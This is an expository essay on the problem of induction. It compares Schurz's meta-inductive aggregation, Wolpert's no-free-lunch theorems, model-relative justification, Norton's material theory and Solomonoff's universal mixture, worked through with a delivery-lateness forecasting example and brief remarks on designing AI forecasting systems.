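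Salmon tested defences of induction by trying to build the same argument for counter-induction. A counter-inductive aggregator follows the predictor with the worst record. If every delivery is late, and the pool contains one predictor that always predicts "late" and another that always predicts "punctual", the aggregator soon settles on the second and is then wrong every day, even though the first is always right. No optimality theorem can hold for such a rule, so a counter-inductivist cannot copy Schurz's argument. That argument therefore improves on Black's defence of induction, which worked equally well for counter-induction.

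The conclusion about object-induction remains open to revision. If clairvoyants began to predict better than scientists, meta-induction would shift weight to the clairvoyants. Pitts, who writes sympathetically about religious prophecy, objected that Schurz cannot leave clairvoyance open as a possibility and then reject it for contradicting science. Schurz replied that he rejects it because of its poor record. He added that reports of miracles typically rest on hearsay or wishful thinking, and do not meet the standards of scientific observation.

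This reply assumes, as Schurz acknowledges, that people can record past events reliably. The theorems make no assumption about future events, but they take the scores as given. If the delivery system's log omitted half of the weather predictor's failures, the guarantee would apply only to the resulting false scores.

The empirical step also requires the best predictor to have more than a narrow lead. Sterkenburg points out that many weaker predictors could together outweigh the leader and pull the combined forecast away from it. He and *Crossing Levels* (2023) also examine the dispute over what the step can establish about future forecasts.

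### Accessible methods and the regress of levels

A method can count as accessible even if its workings are hidden from the aggregator. A delivery company could include a commercial traffic service with a secret algorithm, as long as the service supplied its forecasts and the company could score them. Schurz calls this external access. With internal access, the aggregator can run the method itself, so it can also calculate what the method would have forecast in the past.

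Schurz leaves out inaccessible methods because they cannot affect the decision. He advises forecasters to keep improving their pool of methods, and does not conclude that the accessible ones are good enough.

A sceptic might also ask what justifies meta-induction. Appealing to its own good record would require induction about ways of choosing methods, which would itself need justifying at a further level, and so on. Schurz avoids this regress by justifying meta-induction with a proof instead.

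He also allows other aggregators into the pool. Suppose a second team at the company builds an aggregator that relies on the weather predictor in winter and the base-rate predictor in summer. The company can add it to the pool as a fourth predictor instead of using a third-level rule to choose between the two aggregators. This raises Schurz's bound on the regret rate after 200 days from 0.131 to 0.147, but the guarantee then covers the new aggregator as well. A rule for choosing between aggregators is itself an aggregator, so the company could add it to the pool too.

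### Which rivals the method dominates

A method is optimal if no accessible rival does better in the long run. Schurz says that an access-optimal method also dominates another method if its long-run success is greater in at least one possible world, where a world is a sequence of events together with a pool of predictors. Pettigrew (2024), in *Gerhard Schurz's Optimality Justifications*, reads the result as weak dominance, meaning that using the meta-inductive method is as good as using any one of the original methods in every case and better in some.

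Schurz's meta-inductive method dominates every independent method, which is a method that does not use other predictors' forecasts. By Putnam's construction, each independent method fails on some sequence that another method predicts perfectly. If that other method is in the pool, meta-induction will eventually match it.

Schurz's method also dominates every aggregator that is not access-optimal. These include:

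- all rules that copy a single favourite in each round, however they choose it;
- weighting by raw success rates;
- linear regression, when the loss is absolute;
- certain aggregators that ignore success altogether.

The four deceivers show why no rule that picks a single favourite can be access-optimal. Each time, the deceiver the rule picks is wrong and the other three are right, so the rule is always wrong, while the best deceiver is right at least three quarters of the time.

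Schurz's method does not dominate other access-optimal aggregators. The regret weights he used in 2008 and the exponential weights he now prefers have the same long-run guarantee and differ only in the short run. In *Metainduction*, Schurz (2020) reports simulations with Paul Thorn in which exponential weights avoided large regrets better across all sequences. Regret weights dropped bad predictors faster and did better on regular sequences, where object-induction succeeds. His 2008 paper claimed dominance over every non-inductive strategy, but his later statements are more careful.

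Dominance requires only one world in which the rival does worse, so it does not show that such worlds are common or likely. Critics make this point using no-free-lunch theorems, which average over all sequences.

### Yes-or-no forecasts

When every forecast has to be "late" or "punctual", randomising protects the aggregator only if the event does not depend on the random draw. Schurz considers this condition unacceptable in a solution to Hume's problem, because the solution has to work in every possible world, including one where a demon sees the draw and then makes the forecast false.

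His alternative, which he calls collective meta-induction, uses a group of forecasters who divide their answers in proportion to the weights. Suppose the pool contains the constants "late" and "punctual", each with half of the weight. In a group of ten, five members say "late" and five say "punctual". Even if the demon chooses the event after hearing all ten, five of them will be right.

The group's average regret rate is at most the usual bound plus a rounding term. With two possible outcomes and k members, this term is 1/(2k), which is 0.05 for ten members and 0.005 for a hundred. In one of Schurz's simulations, ten such forecasters faced ten adversarial predictors, and their average success approached that of an aggregator that could forecast any number between 0 and 1.

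One member could still be wrong every time. Schurz answers that the members should cooperate and share their success equally, so that each receives the average. This works for decisions that can be divided. If the weighted forecast of a late delivery is 0.62, a company with 50 vans could schedule 31 for a late delivery and 19 for a punctual one, but a company with one van could not split its schedule this way.

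Randomising is simpler and usually sufficient for a practical system that can keep its random draw secret. Schurz's reason for preferring the collective is good for someone answering Hume, because that person can't assume that there are no demons.

### What to do with special knowledge

A company might have good reason to think that each of its deliveries has the same chance of being late, independent of the others. Laplace's rule suits such cases. After k late deliveries out of n, it puts the probability that the next one will be late at (k + 1)/(n + 2), so 60 late deliveries out of 200 give 0.302. Weighing this rule against worse ones might seem pointless.

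Drawing on earlier work with Thorn, Schurz advises adding the favoured method to the pool and still using the aggregator to weight the predictors. If the company is right about its deliveries, the aggregator's success will approach that of Laplace's rule. If a new motorway changes the pattern, the aggregator can still shift weight to another predictor. Schurz grants that someone who knew the environment for certain should use the best method from the start, but he would monitor the alternatives even then.

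This protection guarantees very little at the beginning. With four predictors and 50 days, Schurz's bound on the regret rate is still 0.29. The company could reduce the possible regret relative to its favourite by giving that predictor a larger starting weight. Under logarithmic loss, four equal weights limit the total regret relative to each predictor to 1.39. If Laplace's rule starts with 0.7 and the others with 0.1 each, the limit falls to 0.36 for Laplace's rule but rises to 2.30 for the others.

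Sterkenburg defends equal weights because they give the strongest single guarantee that covers every predictor. That is a good reason for someone with no relevant knowledge. A company with a well-tested model has less reason to give it the same weight as an untested one, although it would need to justify any unequal weights.

### An epistemic reason or a practical one?

Philosophers often call Reichenbach's argument a pragmatic justification, a label that suggests it gives a reason to act on induction but not to believe its results. Sterkenburg rejects the label. He grants that optimality is weaker than reliability, but argues that succeeding whenever success is possible is still an epistemic goal, as long as "success" means something epistemic. In the prediction game, success means low loss, or closeness to the truth.

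Pettigrew similarly describes Schurz's project as holding that truth is the goal of belief and that rationality requires only doing one's best to reach it. He compares it with the philosopher James Joyce's proof that if someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, another set would be more accurate whatever the world is like. Joyce's proof and Schurz's theorem both supply reasons that people can recognise without further knowledge of the world.

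Joyce's result, however, applies to the beliefs someone holds at one moment, while Schurz's concerns average success over many rounds. Sterkenburg sees that a long-run guarantee cannot justify any particular forecast. An optimal aggregator will still be optimal in the long run if one arbitrarily changes its forecasts for the first thousand rounds. He therefore relies on the short-run bounds.

Those bounds rule out long stretches of arbitrary forecasts, but they allow a single arbitrary forecast. For three predictors and 200 days, Schurz's formula allows a total regret of about 26, while the more exact version of the bound limits exponential weighting to about 21. One day's forecast can add at most 1. An aggregator could therefore use exponential weighting for 199 days, forecast anything on day 200, and still satisfy Schurz's bound on every sequence. Sterkenburg suggests that an aggregator's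 forecasts would be fully justified if it minimised the worst-case regret exactly, and otherwise justified to the extent that it came close. This stricter standard is more promising, but it goes beyond the theorem on which Schurz bases his argument.

Schurz agrees that justifying a method does not automatically justify believing its forecasts. The best available method may be barely better than guessing, and someone can use such a method while suspending judgement about whether tomorrow's delivery will be late. A method may also rely on a theory that its user need not believe. For example, someone who uses Newton's laws to predict a planet's path has reason to accept the predicted positions, but does not have to believe that gravitational forces exist.

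Schurz uses probabilities and action to connect the choice of a method to what an agent should believe. The predictors issue probabilities, and a proper loss such as squared error scores them, so a predictor cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating. Schurz then proposes an optimality principle, under which it is rational for an agent to adopt a probability distribution as her degrees of belief if two conditions hold. The first is that meta-induction recommends the distribution as optimal among the accessible methods. The second is that the agent, who is rational and maximises expected utility, has to act as if she preferred one of the available distributions.

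For example, suppose an extra driver costs €30 and a late delivery costs €100 if no extra driver is booked. Booking the driver makes sense only if the probability of a late delivery is above 0.3. The company must either book or not, so it has to act as if the probability were above or below 0.3. If the aggregator's forecast is 0.62, the company should book. Schurz adds that coherence requires people's stated beliefs to match the beliefs implied by their actions, so the company should also believe that the probability is above 0.3.

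The principle is plausible for decisions like this one, but it makes the justification of belief partly practical. It does not apply to forecasts that nobody has to act on. It also does not answer BonJour's complaint, since the need to act is not evidence that a late delivery is likely. Sterkenburg's defence works better for the method, which aims at accuracy whether or not anyone acts, than for the belief Schurz derives from it.

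### Applying the view to an AI system

An AI system built on Schurz's view would score every predictor in its pool on every event, including predictors it had barely used. If its users wanted probabilities, it would need to use a proper loss. It would report the exponentially weighted average of the predictions instead of copying the current leader, even if that predictor had led for a long time. Its designers would add any model they trusted to the pool, along with any rival aggregator.

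The designers would also have to keep supplying predictors that learn from events directly. Schurz cites a computer tournament that Rendell and colleagues ran in 2010, in which programs that copied others did much better than those that learned for themselves. When the copiers played only against one another, they did worse. Schurz argues from such results that a population does best if about 10 to 20 per cent of its members learn individually. A forecasting system whose predictors all copy one another has the same weakness, because its aggregator can only choose among versions of the same forecast.

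## The view that every choice rests on assumptions about the world

Schurz holds that a good record can justify relying on a predictor without assuming anything about how events behave. David Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, has argued since the early 1990s that any preference for one learning method over another depends on such an assumption. He concluded in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that anyone who fits rules to data and uses them in the real world implicitly assumes something about the physical universe. His later no-free-lunch theorems compare learning methods across every way the world could be. Schurz called the result "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism" in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2016).

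### Equal averages

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, considers supervised learning, in which a system learns a rule from examples. The true rule, which he calls the target, gives an output for every possible input. A learning algorithm receives a training set of examples and produces a hypothesis, its guess at the whole rule. Wolpert measures off-training-set loss, which counts only errors on inputs outside the training set, because an algorithm could otherwise score well by memorising the examples.

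Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal, but the example works equally well with deliveries. Suppose that three yes-or-no features (rain, weekend and holiday) fully determine whether a delivery is late. There are then eight kinds of day. If the company has seen six of them, four targets fit its records, one for each way of labelling the other two. Whatever an algorithm forecasts for those two kinds of day, it gets both right under one target, one right under two targets, and neither right under the last. Averaged over the four targets, every algorithm therefore has an error rate of 1/2 on the unseen kinds of day.

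In general, let f be a target, m the number of examples and c a value of the off-training-set loss. For a loss of 0 when a forecast is right and 1 when it is wrong, Wolpert proved that the sum over all targets

Σ<sub>f</sub> P(c | f, m)

is the same for every learning algorithm. An algorithm that does better than another on some targets must do correspondingly worse on the rest. One consequence concerns cross-validation, which chooses the method that did best on examples held back from its training. Averaged over all targets, it does no better than anti-cross-validation, which chooses the method that did worst.

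The theorem carries over to forecasting because the next event is always outside the training set. Three deliveries, each with two possible outcomes, have eight possible sequences. At each step, one outcome makes a given forecasting rule right and the other makes it wrong. Each of the 128 possible rules that Sterkenburg and Grünwald count for three days therefore makes no mistakes on one sequence, one mistake on three sequences, two on three, and three on one.

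Wolpert (2021) argues in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that it does not help to reply that some targets are more likely than others unless one says which ones. He also has a theorem that any two algorithms have the same expected loss when one averages uniformly over all priors, which here are probability distributions over targets. If algorithm A has a lower expected loss than algorithm B under some priors, it must therefore do correspondingly worse under others.

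Wolpert's theorems assume that algorithms have no access to future events, whereas the regret theorems hold even if the pool includes a clairvoyant predictor. Wolpert stresses that his theorems do not assume that the universe draws its targets at random, or that a uniform prior is the right way to express ignorance.

### The role of the loss function

The full theorem requires what Wolpert calls a homogeneous loss. For each value of the loss, the number of outcomes that produce it must be the same for every forecast. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, objects that this excludes any loss that treats a forecast of 0.9 as better than 0.1 when the event is 1. A weaker theorem requires only that the sum of the losses over all outcomes be the same for every forecast. Absolute loss on yes-or-no events meets this condition, since the loss for a forecast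 of p is either p or 1 − p, and these add up to 1. Every forecaster therefore has an average absolute loss of 1/2 over all binary sequences, as in the earlier coin-flip calculation.

Squared loss does not meet the condition, because its average over the two outcomes, 1/4 + (p − 1/2)², depends on the forecast p. The table gives this average for four constant forecasts. It is also each forecast's average loss over all sequences.

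| Forecast | Absolute loss | Squared loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | infinite |

Wolpert (1995) himself pointed out that squared loss allows some algorithms to do better than others without any assumption about targets. This doesn't support induction, because the best forecaster by this measure always forecasts 0.5 and learns nothing. An inductive forecaster still has the same average loss as its mirror image, which forecasts 1 − p whenever the first forecasts p. Schurz notes that squared loss increases meta-induction's short-run advantages, but it does so by rewarding forecasts that averaging keeps away from the extremes, and a forecaster can avoid extremes without learning from the past.

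### How both sets of theorems can be true

Wolpert's theorems compare the average performance of two algorithms, with each average calculated separately. The regret theorems limit how far an aggregator can fall behind a predictor on the same sequence. Two forecasters can have equal averages even though one is never far behind the other.

For example, suppose the pool contains the constant predictors "late" and "punctual", the loss is absolute, and an aggregator uses exponential weighting tuned for 200 days. On any sequence, the aggregator's total loss is at most 8.3 more than that of "punctual". If every delivery is late, "punctual" has a total loss of 200 and the aggregator has a total loss of 4.4. The difference between them still averages zero over all sequences, as Wolpert's theorem implies, because the aggregator has a slightly higher loss than "punctual" on more than half of them, which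 offsets its large gains on others.

Wolpert explains the regret theorems in this way too. He calls such differences head-to-head distinctions, and says they arise because the errors of different algorithms can be correlated. On his account, meta-induction is one of several free lunches. He compares it to Parrondo's paradox, in which a player comes out ahead by alternating between two losing games. He does not oppose combining methods in practice. He has worked on stacking, which learns how to combine several methods, and reports that it outperformed 203 other algorithms at predicting links in networks.

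Schurz largely accepts this account of the short run. He and Wolpert disagree about whether a head-to-head advantage is a reason to prefer a method. Wolpert says it is not a reason under the usual forms of Bayesian decision theory, which rank methods by expected loss alone. This is correct for someone who already has a prior. But Hume's sceptic denies that anyone has grounds for one, and a person without a prior cannot calculate an expected loss. That person can sensibly want a limit on regret that holds for every sequence.

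### Whether the theorems depend on a uniform prior

Schurz objects that Wolpert's theorems depend on a uniform prior over sequences, which is the prior least favorable to induction. Under that prior, the probability that the next delivery will be late is still 1/2 after 200 late ones in a row. Wolpert replies that the objection is "simply wrong", because the theorems only add up results over targets and his other version of them averages over all priors.

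Schurz answers that an unweighted sum gives every target equal weight, and that averaging over priors only replaces a uniform distribution over targets with a uniform distribution over priors. He gives the example of a single event whose probability p could be anything from 0 to 1. The average of p is 1/2, the same probability the event gets from a uniform distribution over its two outcomes.

The illustration is too simple, because with more than one event, the choice of which priors to average over determines whether learning from experience is possible. Two deliveries have four possible sequences. Averaging over every way of dividing probability among the four gives each of them 1/4, by symmetry, so Schurz's conclusion holds for Wolpert's theorem. But suppose one averages evenly over only those priors that give both deliveries the same independent chance p of being late. The probability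 that both are late is then the average of p², or 1/3, and after one late delivery the probability of another is 2/3. This is Laplace's rule, which uses past events to predict later ones.

Wolpert is right that his theorems, as mathematics, imply nothing about how likely each target is, but Schurz is right that they show two algorithms to be equally good only if one gives the targets equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald side with Schurz here. They add that because Wolpert has not justified his own weighting, he is wrong to put the burden of proof on users of an algorithm by asking them to show that the true prior favours it.

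The theorems are still useful against anyone who tries to justify induction by counting sequences. The philosopher White argued that far more sequences are friendly to induction than unfriendly. Schurz (2019) used Wolpert's result against this argument in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*.

Schurz argues that the uniform prior hides meta-induction's long-run advantages by giving probability zero to the worlds where they occur. For example, the share of late deliveries settles at 70 per cent in uncountably many infinite sequences, but the total probability of these sequences under the uniform prior is zero. Schurz thinks nobody should rule out such worlds from the start. This is reasonable, but it is a judgement about which possibilities deserve weight, and it does not follow from the regret theorems.

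Wolpert also accuses Schurz of favouring a different prior, which is uniform over frequencies. For four deliveries, this prior gives each possible number of late ones a probability of 1/5, so four late deliveries in a row get 1/5 instead of 1/16. Wolpert objects that statistical physics relies on distributions that are uniform over patterns and supported by thousands of experiments. Schurz replies that he never endorsed the frequency prior, and that Wolpert has confused physical probabilities with the degrees of belief someone should have before any evidence. Schurz is right on both points. The regret bounds hold on each sequence separately, so they need no prior, and experiments can't show what someone should believe before seeing any evidence.

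### Rivals outside the pool

Wolpert's most direct challenge to meta-induction uses two learning algorithms. The majority algorithm forecasts whichever output was more common in the examples, and the anti-majority algorithm forecasts the other. If the target is constant, cross-validation chooses the majority algorithm and is always right, while anti-cross-validation, which chooses the algorithm that cross-validation rejects, is always wrong. But anti-cross-validation has an average loss of 1/2 over all targets, so its loss must be below 1/2 on some others. On those targets cross-validation has a loss above 1/2, because the two always make opposite forecasts. Wolpert concludes that no such method is sure to succeed whenever any method does.

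Schurz accepts the construction but points out that it gives cross-validation no access to its rival's forecasts. Once the rival joins the pool, an access-optimal aggregator will do as well as the rival in the long run, though with a slightly higher regret bound. Wolpert has refuted the claim of optimality among all methods, but access-optimality covers only methods in the pool.

His argument is weaker when he introduces the regret results through imitate-the-best and says that this rule's guarantee always holds. Schurz points out that the rule is not optimal on every sequence.

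### How much the guarantee offers science

Wolpert argues that the regret theorems do little to justify actual science, mainly because scientists do not revise their theories after every observation and consider only a few theories at a time.

The first reason is a good one. Suppose the delivery system has three predictors but can change their weights only every 50 days. It then makes only four choices in 200 days, and the bound on its regret rate rises from 0.05 to 0.37. The second reason weakens Wolpert's objection, because a smaller pool makes the guarantee stronger. So his objection is serious for theories that scientists revise once in a generation, but weak for a system that updates every evening.

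### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think a weaker result survives the criticism of uniform averaging. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. Putnam's construction is one example. Every such algorithm is therefore biased towards some situations.

One response is to look for a single bias that is suitable everywhere. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defends a preference for simplicity as such a bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead observe that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model. The model is a set of candidate rules or probability distributions that expresses the user's assumptions, and the algorithm needs to do well only relative to that model.

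Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the candidate rule with the fewest errors on the training set. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 past deliveries, each drawn independently from the same distribution. The expected error rate of the chosen rule on new deliveries is then at most 0.019 above that of the best candidate. The opposite method picks the rule with the most errors, and its expected error rate is within 0.019 of the worst candidate's. They conclude that it would be absurd to call the two methods equally justified.

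This does not contradict Wolpert's theorem. When there are very many possible inputs and we average uniformly over targets, the best and worst candidates are both wrong about half the time. The two methods have the same average because there is almost nothing worth learning from the candidates.

An aggregator fits this account well, since it also takes two inputs, the record and a pool of predictors. Its guarantee is in one way more general than that of empirical risk minimisation, because it doesn't require deliveries to come from a stable source. But the guarantee only limits regret on the events that occur, whereas assuming stable sampling allows a conclusion about new deliveries.

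Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that their account does not answer Hume. The user still has to justify the model, which will usually require earlier inductions with their own assumptions. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of confusing the claim that every induction needs some assumption with the claim that all inductions need the same one. The second claim does not follow from the first. A company can therefore defend its beliefs about rain and traffic without first proving that nature is uniform, although a persistent sceptic can still ask it to justify each belief in turn.

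### Local facts

The philosopher John Norton goes further and denies that universal rules of induction exist. His material theory of induction holds that each good inductive inference gets its warrant from facts about its particular subject. *Author's responses* (Norton, 2021) gives the example of Marie Curie, who inferred from tiny samples that radium chloride always forms crystals like those of barium chloride. She could also have described her sample as a crystal in Paris or at 20°C, but generalising from those descriptions would have failed. Her inference was good because mineralogists had found that each substance generally has a characteristic crystal form.

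In *The material theory of object-induction and the universal optimality of meta-induction*, Schurz and Thorn (2020) object that each warranting fact needs a more general fact to support it, until the argument becomes circular. Norton replies that science has no such hierarchy. Its findings support one another in a tangled network, and one can justify any established finding by pointing to others. He accepts that the network contains circles but considers them harmless. This describes scientific reasoning well, but it is less convincing against a sceptic. Norton requires the warranting facts to be true, and the sceptic asks how anyone could tell a true network from one that is merely consistent.

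Schurz and Thorn nevertheless regard the two theories as complementary. Meta-induction explains why one should follow successful methods, and Norton's theory explains which local regularities make some inductive methods successful.

Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, replies that Norton's theory and meta-induction conflict. Norton's theory is "memoryless", because whether an inference is justified depends on the background facts and not on the method's past success. Curie's inference is therefore justified at once under Norton's theory, while meta-induction would not have favoured it until the method behind it had built up a record. Bakshi adds that Schurz defends finite pools of methods by appealing to the limits of human minds, which play no role in Norton's theory.

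The first point shows that the theories can disagree, but the example is weaker than it looks. Curie's inference had no record of its own, but it applied a method that crystallographers had used for about a century, and meta-induction could count the method's record. The second point matters less, because Norton himself distinguishes what makes an inference good from how someone can know that it is good. Human limits affect only how someone can know, and a theory of how to choose predictors has to address that question.

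In practice, a company can use both theories. It can use background facts to choose which predictors to add and set their starting weights, then correct those weights based on the predictors' records.

### Stating the assumptions of an AI system

On this view, the designers of a forecasting system should state the assumptions behind its pool. The weather predictor, for example, depends on rain slowing traffic between the depot and the shop. If the company moved its depot next door to the shop, anyone who knew of this assumption could immediately discount the predictor's 200-day record. An aggregator given only the scores could not discount it until the predictor began to fail. The designers should also say whether they expect the process behind the deliveries to be stable, because a claim based on cross-validation depends on this and a regret bound does not.

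They should also explain their choice of loss, because it can change which predictor leads. Absolute loss can favour a predictor that exaggerates over one that reports accurate probabilities, while squared loss favours the accurate one. The choice depends less on how the world works than on what the company wants from a forecast, but a predictor's record of success means little unless we know which loss was used to score it.

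Some assumptions are hard to state. Sterkenburg and Grünwald single out deep learning, in which large neural networks can represent almost any rule and the training procedure itself favours some rules over others. One can therefore learn little about the designers' assumptions from the set of rules a network could represent. If the weather predictor were such a network, its designers could describe its training data and the conditions in which they had tested it, but they might not be able to say which assumptions about rain its predictions depend on.

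## The Bayesian view: weigh every computable predictor in advance

Bayesians state their assumptions about the world as a prior, a probability distribution they adopt before seeing the evidence and then revise by Bayes's rule. For a forecasting system, the prior can be a set of starting weights on a pool of predictors. The most ambitious version of this view includes every predictor that a computer could run, so that nobody has to choose among them beforehand.

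### One mixture against infinitely many predictors

The Bayesian mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any predictor in its pool by at most −ln w, where w is that predictor's starting weight. The pool can be infinite as long as it is countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The size of the bound depends on how fast the starting weights decline. If predictor number k starts with weight 1/2<sup>k</sup>, the bound for the millionth predictor is about 693,000. If it starts with 1/(k(k + 1)), the weights still add up to 1, but the bound for the millionth predictor is only 27.6. Infinitely many predictors can't all start with the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity, so some predictors must start with more weight than others before there is any evidence.

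If one predictor in the pool is always right and certain, the mixture's predictions converge to that predictor's. The predictor's total loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most −ln w. When the mixture gives probability p to what happens, its loss is −ln p, which is at least 1 − p. The sum of 1 − p is therefore at most −ln w, even over an infinite run, so p must approach 1. Similarly, if events are random and follow one of the probability distributions in the pool, the mixture's forecasts approach the true probabilities with probability 1.

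### Solomonoff's mixture

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture of all computable predictors. A predictor is computable if some program can calculate each of its forecasts to any desired precision in finite time. Every program is a finite string of 0s and 1s, so there are only countably many computable predictors.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain the construction and defend it as a solution to the problem of induction. It uses a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Instead of writing a program for it, one feeds it the results of coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Most random programs produce nothing useful, but a few produce output that begins with x, the sequence of events observed so far. Solomonoff's probability M(x) is the chance that this happens. A particular program of ℓ bits comes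 up with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so

M(x) = Σ 2<sup>−length(p)</sup>,

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x and which would no longer produce x if one removed bits from its end. The forecast that the next event will be 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the sequence x followed by a 1.

For example, suppose three deliveries have all been late, which we record as 1, 1, 1, and only two programs produce that sequence. A program of 5 bits prints 1s forever, and a program of 8 bits prints three 1s and then 0s forever. They contribute 1/32 and 1/256, so the probability of a fourth late delivery is 8/9. On a real universal machine infinitely many programs would contribute, but each extra bit would still halve a program's weight.

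Rathmanner and Hutter also give a second form of the mixture, which agrees with M up to a constant factor. It gives each predictor a starting weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that predictor. The regret relative to that predictor is then at most K ln 2. Forecasting 0.5 has a logarithmic loss of ln 2 each day, so the regret relative to a predictor that needs 1,000 bits can be as large as the total loss from forecasting 0.5 for 1,000 days. A company with 200 days of records gets no useful guarantee relative to such a predictor.

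The bound can improve as evidence comes in. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one complicated image, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound on total errors is on the order of a million, but once the image has appeared, a short program can copy it, so the bound on later errors is small. They add that this bound does not assume that the future resembles the past, because it becomes weaker if the future needs a long new description. This is correct, but the company cannot tell from its records how long that description will be, so it cannot use the bound to determine whether the pattern of deliveries is about to change.

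Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, distinguishes two senses in which such a mixture might be universal. It is universally reliable if its forecasts approach the true probabilities whenever a computable process produces the events. This amounts to reliability in every possible world only if we assume that nature is computable. The mixture is universally optimal if its regret relative to each computable predictor stays below a fixed number on every sequence, including sequences that no program could produce. Universal optimality requires only that forecasters use computable methods, which is much easier to accept. It also resembles what Reichenbach wanted, a method that succeeds whenever any method can.

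### Putnam's construction

Putnam had already argued in 1963 that no such method could be computable. He was criticizing the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose inductive logic assigned a probability to each prediction given the evidence. Putnam read Carnap's programme as an attempt to design the cleverest possible learning machine. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of the proof in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. This version extends the construction from yes-or-no forecasts to probabilities. At each step, one calculates the predictor's probability of a 1, then makes the event 0 if this probability is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The table applies this to Laplace's rule.

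| Day | Probability of "late" | Event | Probability given to the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | late | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | punctual | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | late | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | punctual | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1/2 | late | 1/2 |
| 6 | 4/7 | punctual | 3/7 |

The predictor never gives the actual event a probability above one half, so it loses at least ln 2 every day, or about 139 over 200 days. But if the predictor is computable, so is the sequence, because a program can carry out the construction. Another computable predictor can then follow the same steps and forecast every event with certainty. Here, it only has to alternate between "late" and "punctual".

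Every computable predictor therefore has unbounded regret relative to some other computable predictor. The mixture of all computable predictors has bounded regret relative to each of them, so it cannot be computable. No program can assemble the pool, because that would require listing exactly the programs that always give a forecast. Some programs run forever without giving one, and no general procedure can detect all of them.

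Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous, avoided this difficulty by also including programs that may get stuck. The mixture's probabilities for "late" and "punctual" can then add up to less than 1, because some of the weight belongs to programs that never produce another event. Including these programs makes it possible to approximate M(x) from below, by running all programs for longer and longer and adding each program's weight once its output begins with x.

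However, a forecast is the ratio of two such numbers. Both may still be rising, so the estimated forecast can move up or down, and nobody can tell how close it is to the true value. Sterkenburg concludes that the mixture does not escape Putnam's argument. If a company uses a program to decide when to stop the approximation and issue a forecast, the result is a computable predictor, which Putnam's construction defeats. If no program can decide when to stop, the company has no method it can follow.

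Putnam thought scientists could do better by using the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, a scientist who follows this method will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that both this method and the Bayesian one can succeed if someone supplies the right hypothesis, but that neither can succeed on every computable sequence if a fixed program supplies all the hypotheses.

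Schurz's restriction to accessible methods also makes success depend on which predictors people supply. If the three delivery predictors are computable, so is the aggregator that combines them, and Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which the aggregator fails. Schurz does not dispute this, because the predictor that succeeds on that sequence is outside the pool. If someone adds it, the enlarged aggregator fails on another sequence, so no computable pool is complete.

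Solomonoff's mixture competes with every computable predictor, but nobody can run it. For a system that must issue forecasts, Schurz's aggregator is the better choice because companies can already use it, although it competes only with the predictors it has and does nothing to find the missing ones.

### An ideal to approximate

Solomonoff thought his mixture could still serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess, which would require searching far more possible games than any computer can examine. Yet chess programs that search only a small fraction of those games can beat the best human players.

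Context tree weighting is a practical approximation of this approach. Each tree specifies how many of the latest events affect the forecast, and this number can depend on what those events were. There are 458,330 trees with a depth of at most five, yet the algorithm can efficiently calculate a mixture of all of them. This is a success for Bayesian mixtures, but the guarantee covers only those trees. The algorithm will not help much if deliveries depend on the date.

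Sterkenburg (2026) argues that the ideal gives almost no guidance. Every computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made the mixture attractive. Any existing prediction method also counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limits on running time. In his view, advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

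He is also sceptical that the theory justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. One can build the same class of mixtures from any computable starting weights, as long as every predictor in the enlarged pool gets a positive weight. The proof of universal reliability relies on these positive weights, not on the preference for short programs. The preference might still help in practice, but the theory does not show that it does.

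This matters for attempts to explain why neural networks work so well. Mingard and colleagues found in an experiment that randomly chosen network settings tend to produce functions that a common compression method can describe briefly. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but sees no reason to treat this compression method as a stand-in for universal simplicity. Researchers still have to ask which kinds of data suit the networks' particular bias.

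### Where the prior comes from

The length of a program depends on its programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine that runs it. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so program lengths on two machines differ by at most the length of the translator. If the translator has 1,000 bits, a predictor's weight on one machine could be 2<sup>1,000</sup> times its weight on the other, though defenders often treat the difference in length as a harmless constant.

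Rathmanner and Hutter grant that for a short sequence, one can choose a machine that predicts any continuation. They reply that the choice of machine matters less as the data grow, and that placing all existing scientific knowledge before the new observations makes the record long from the start.

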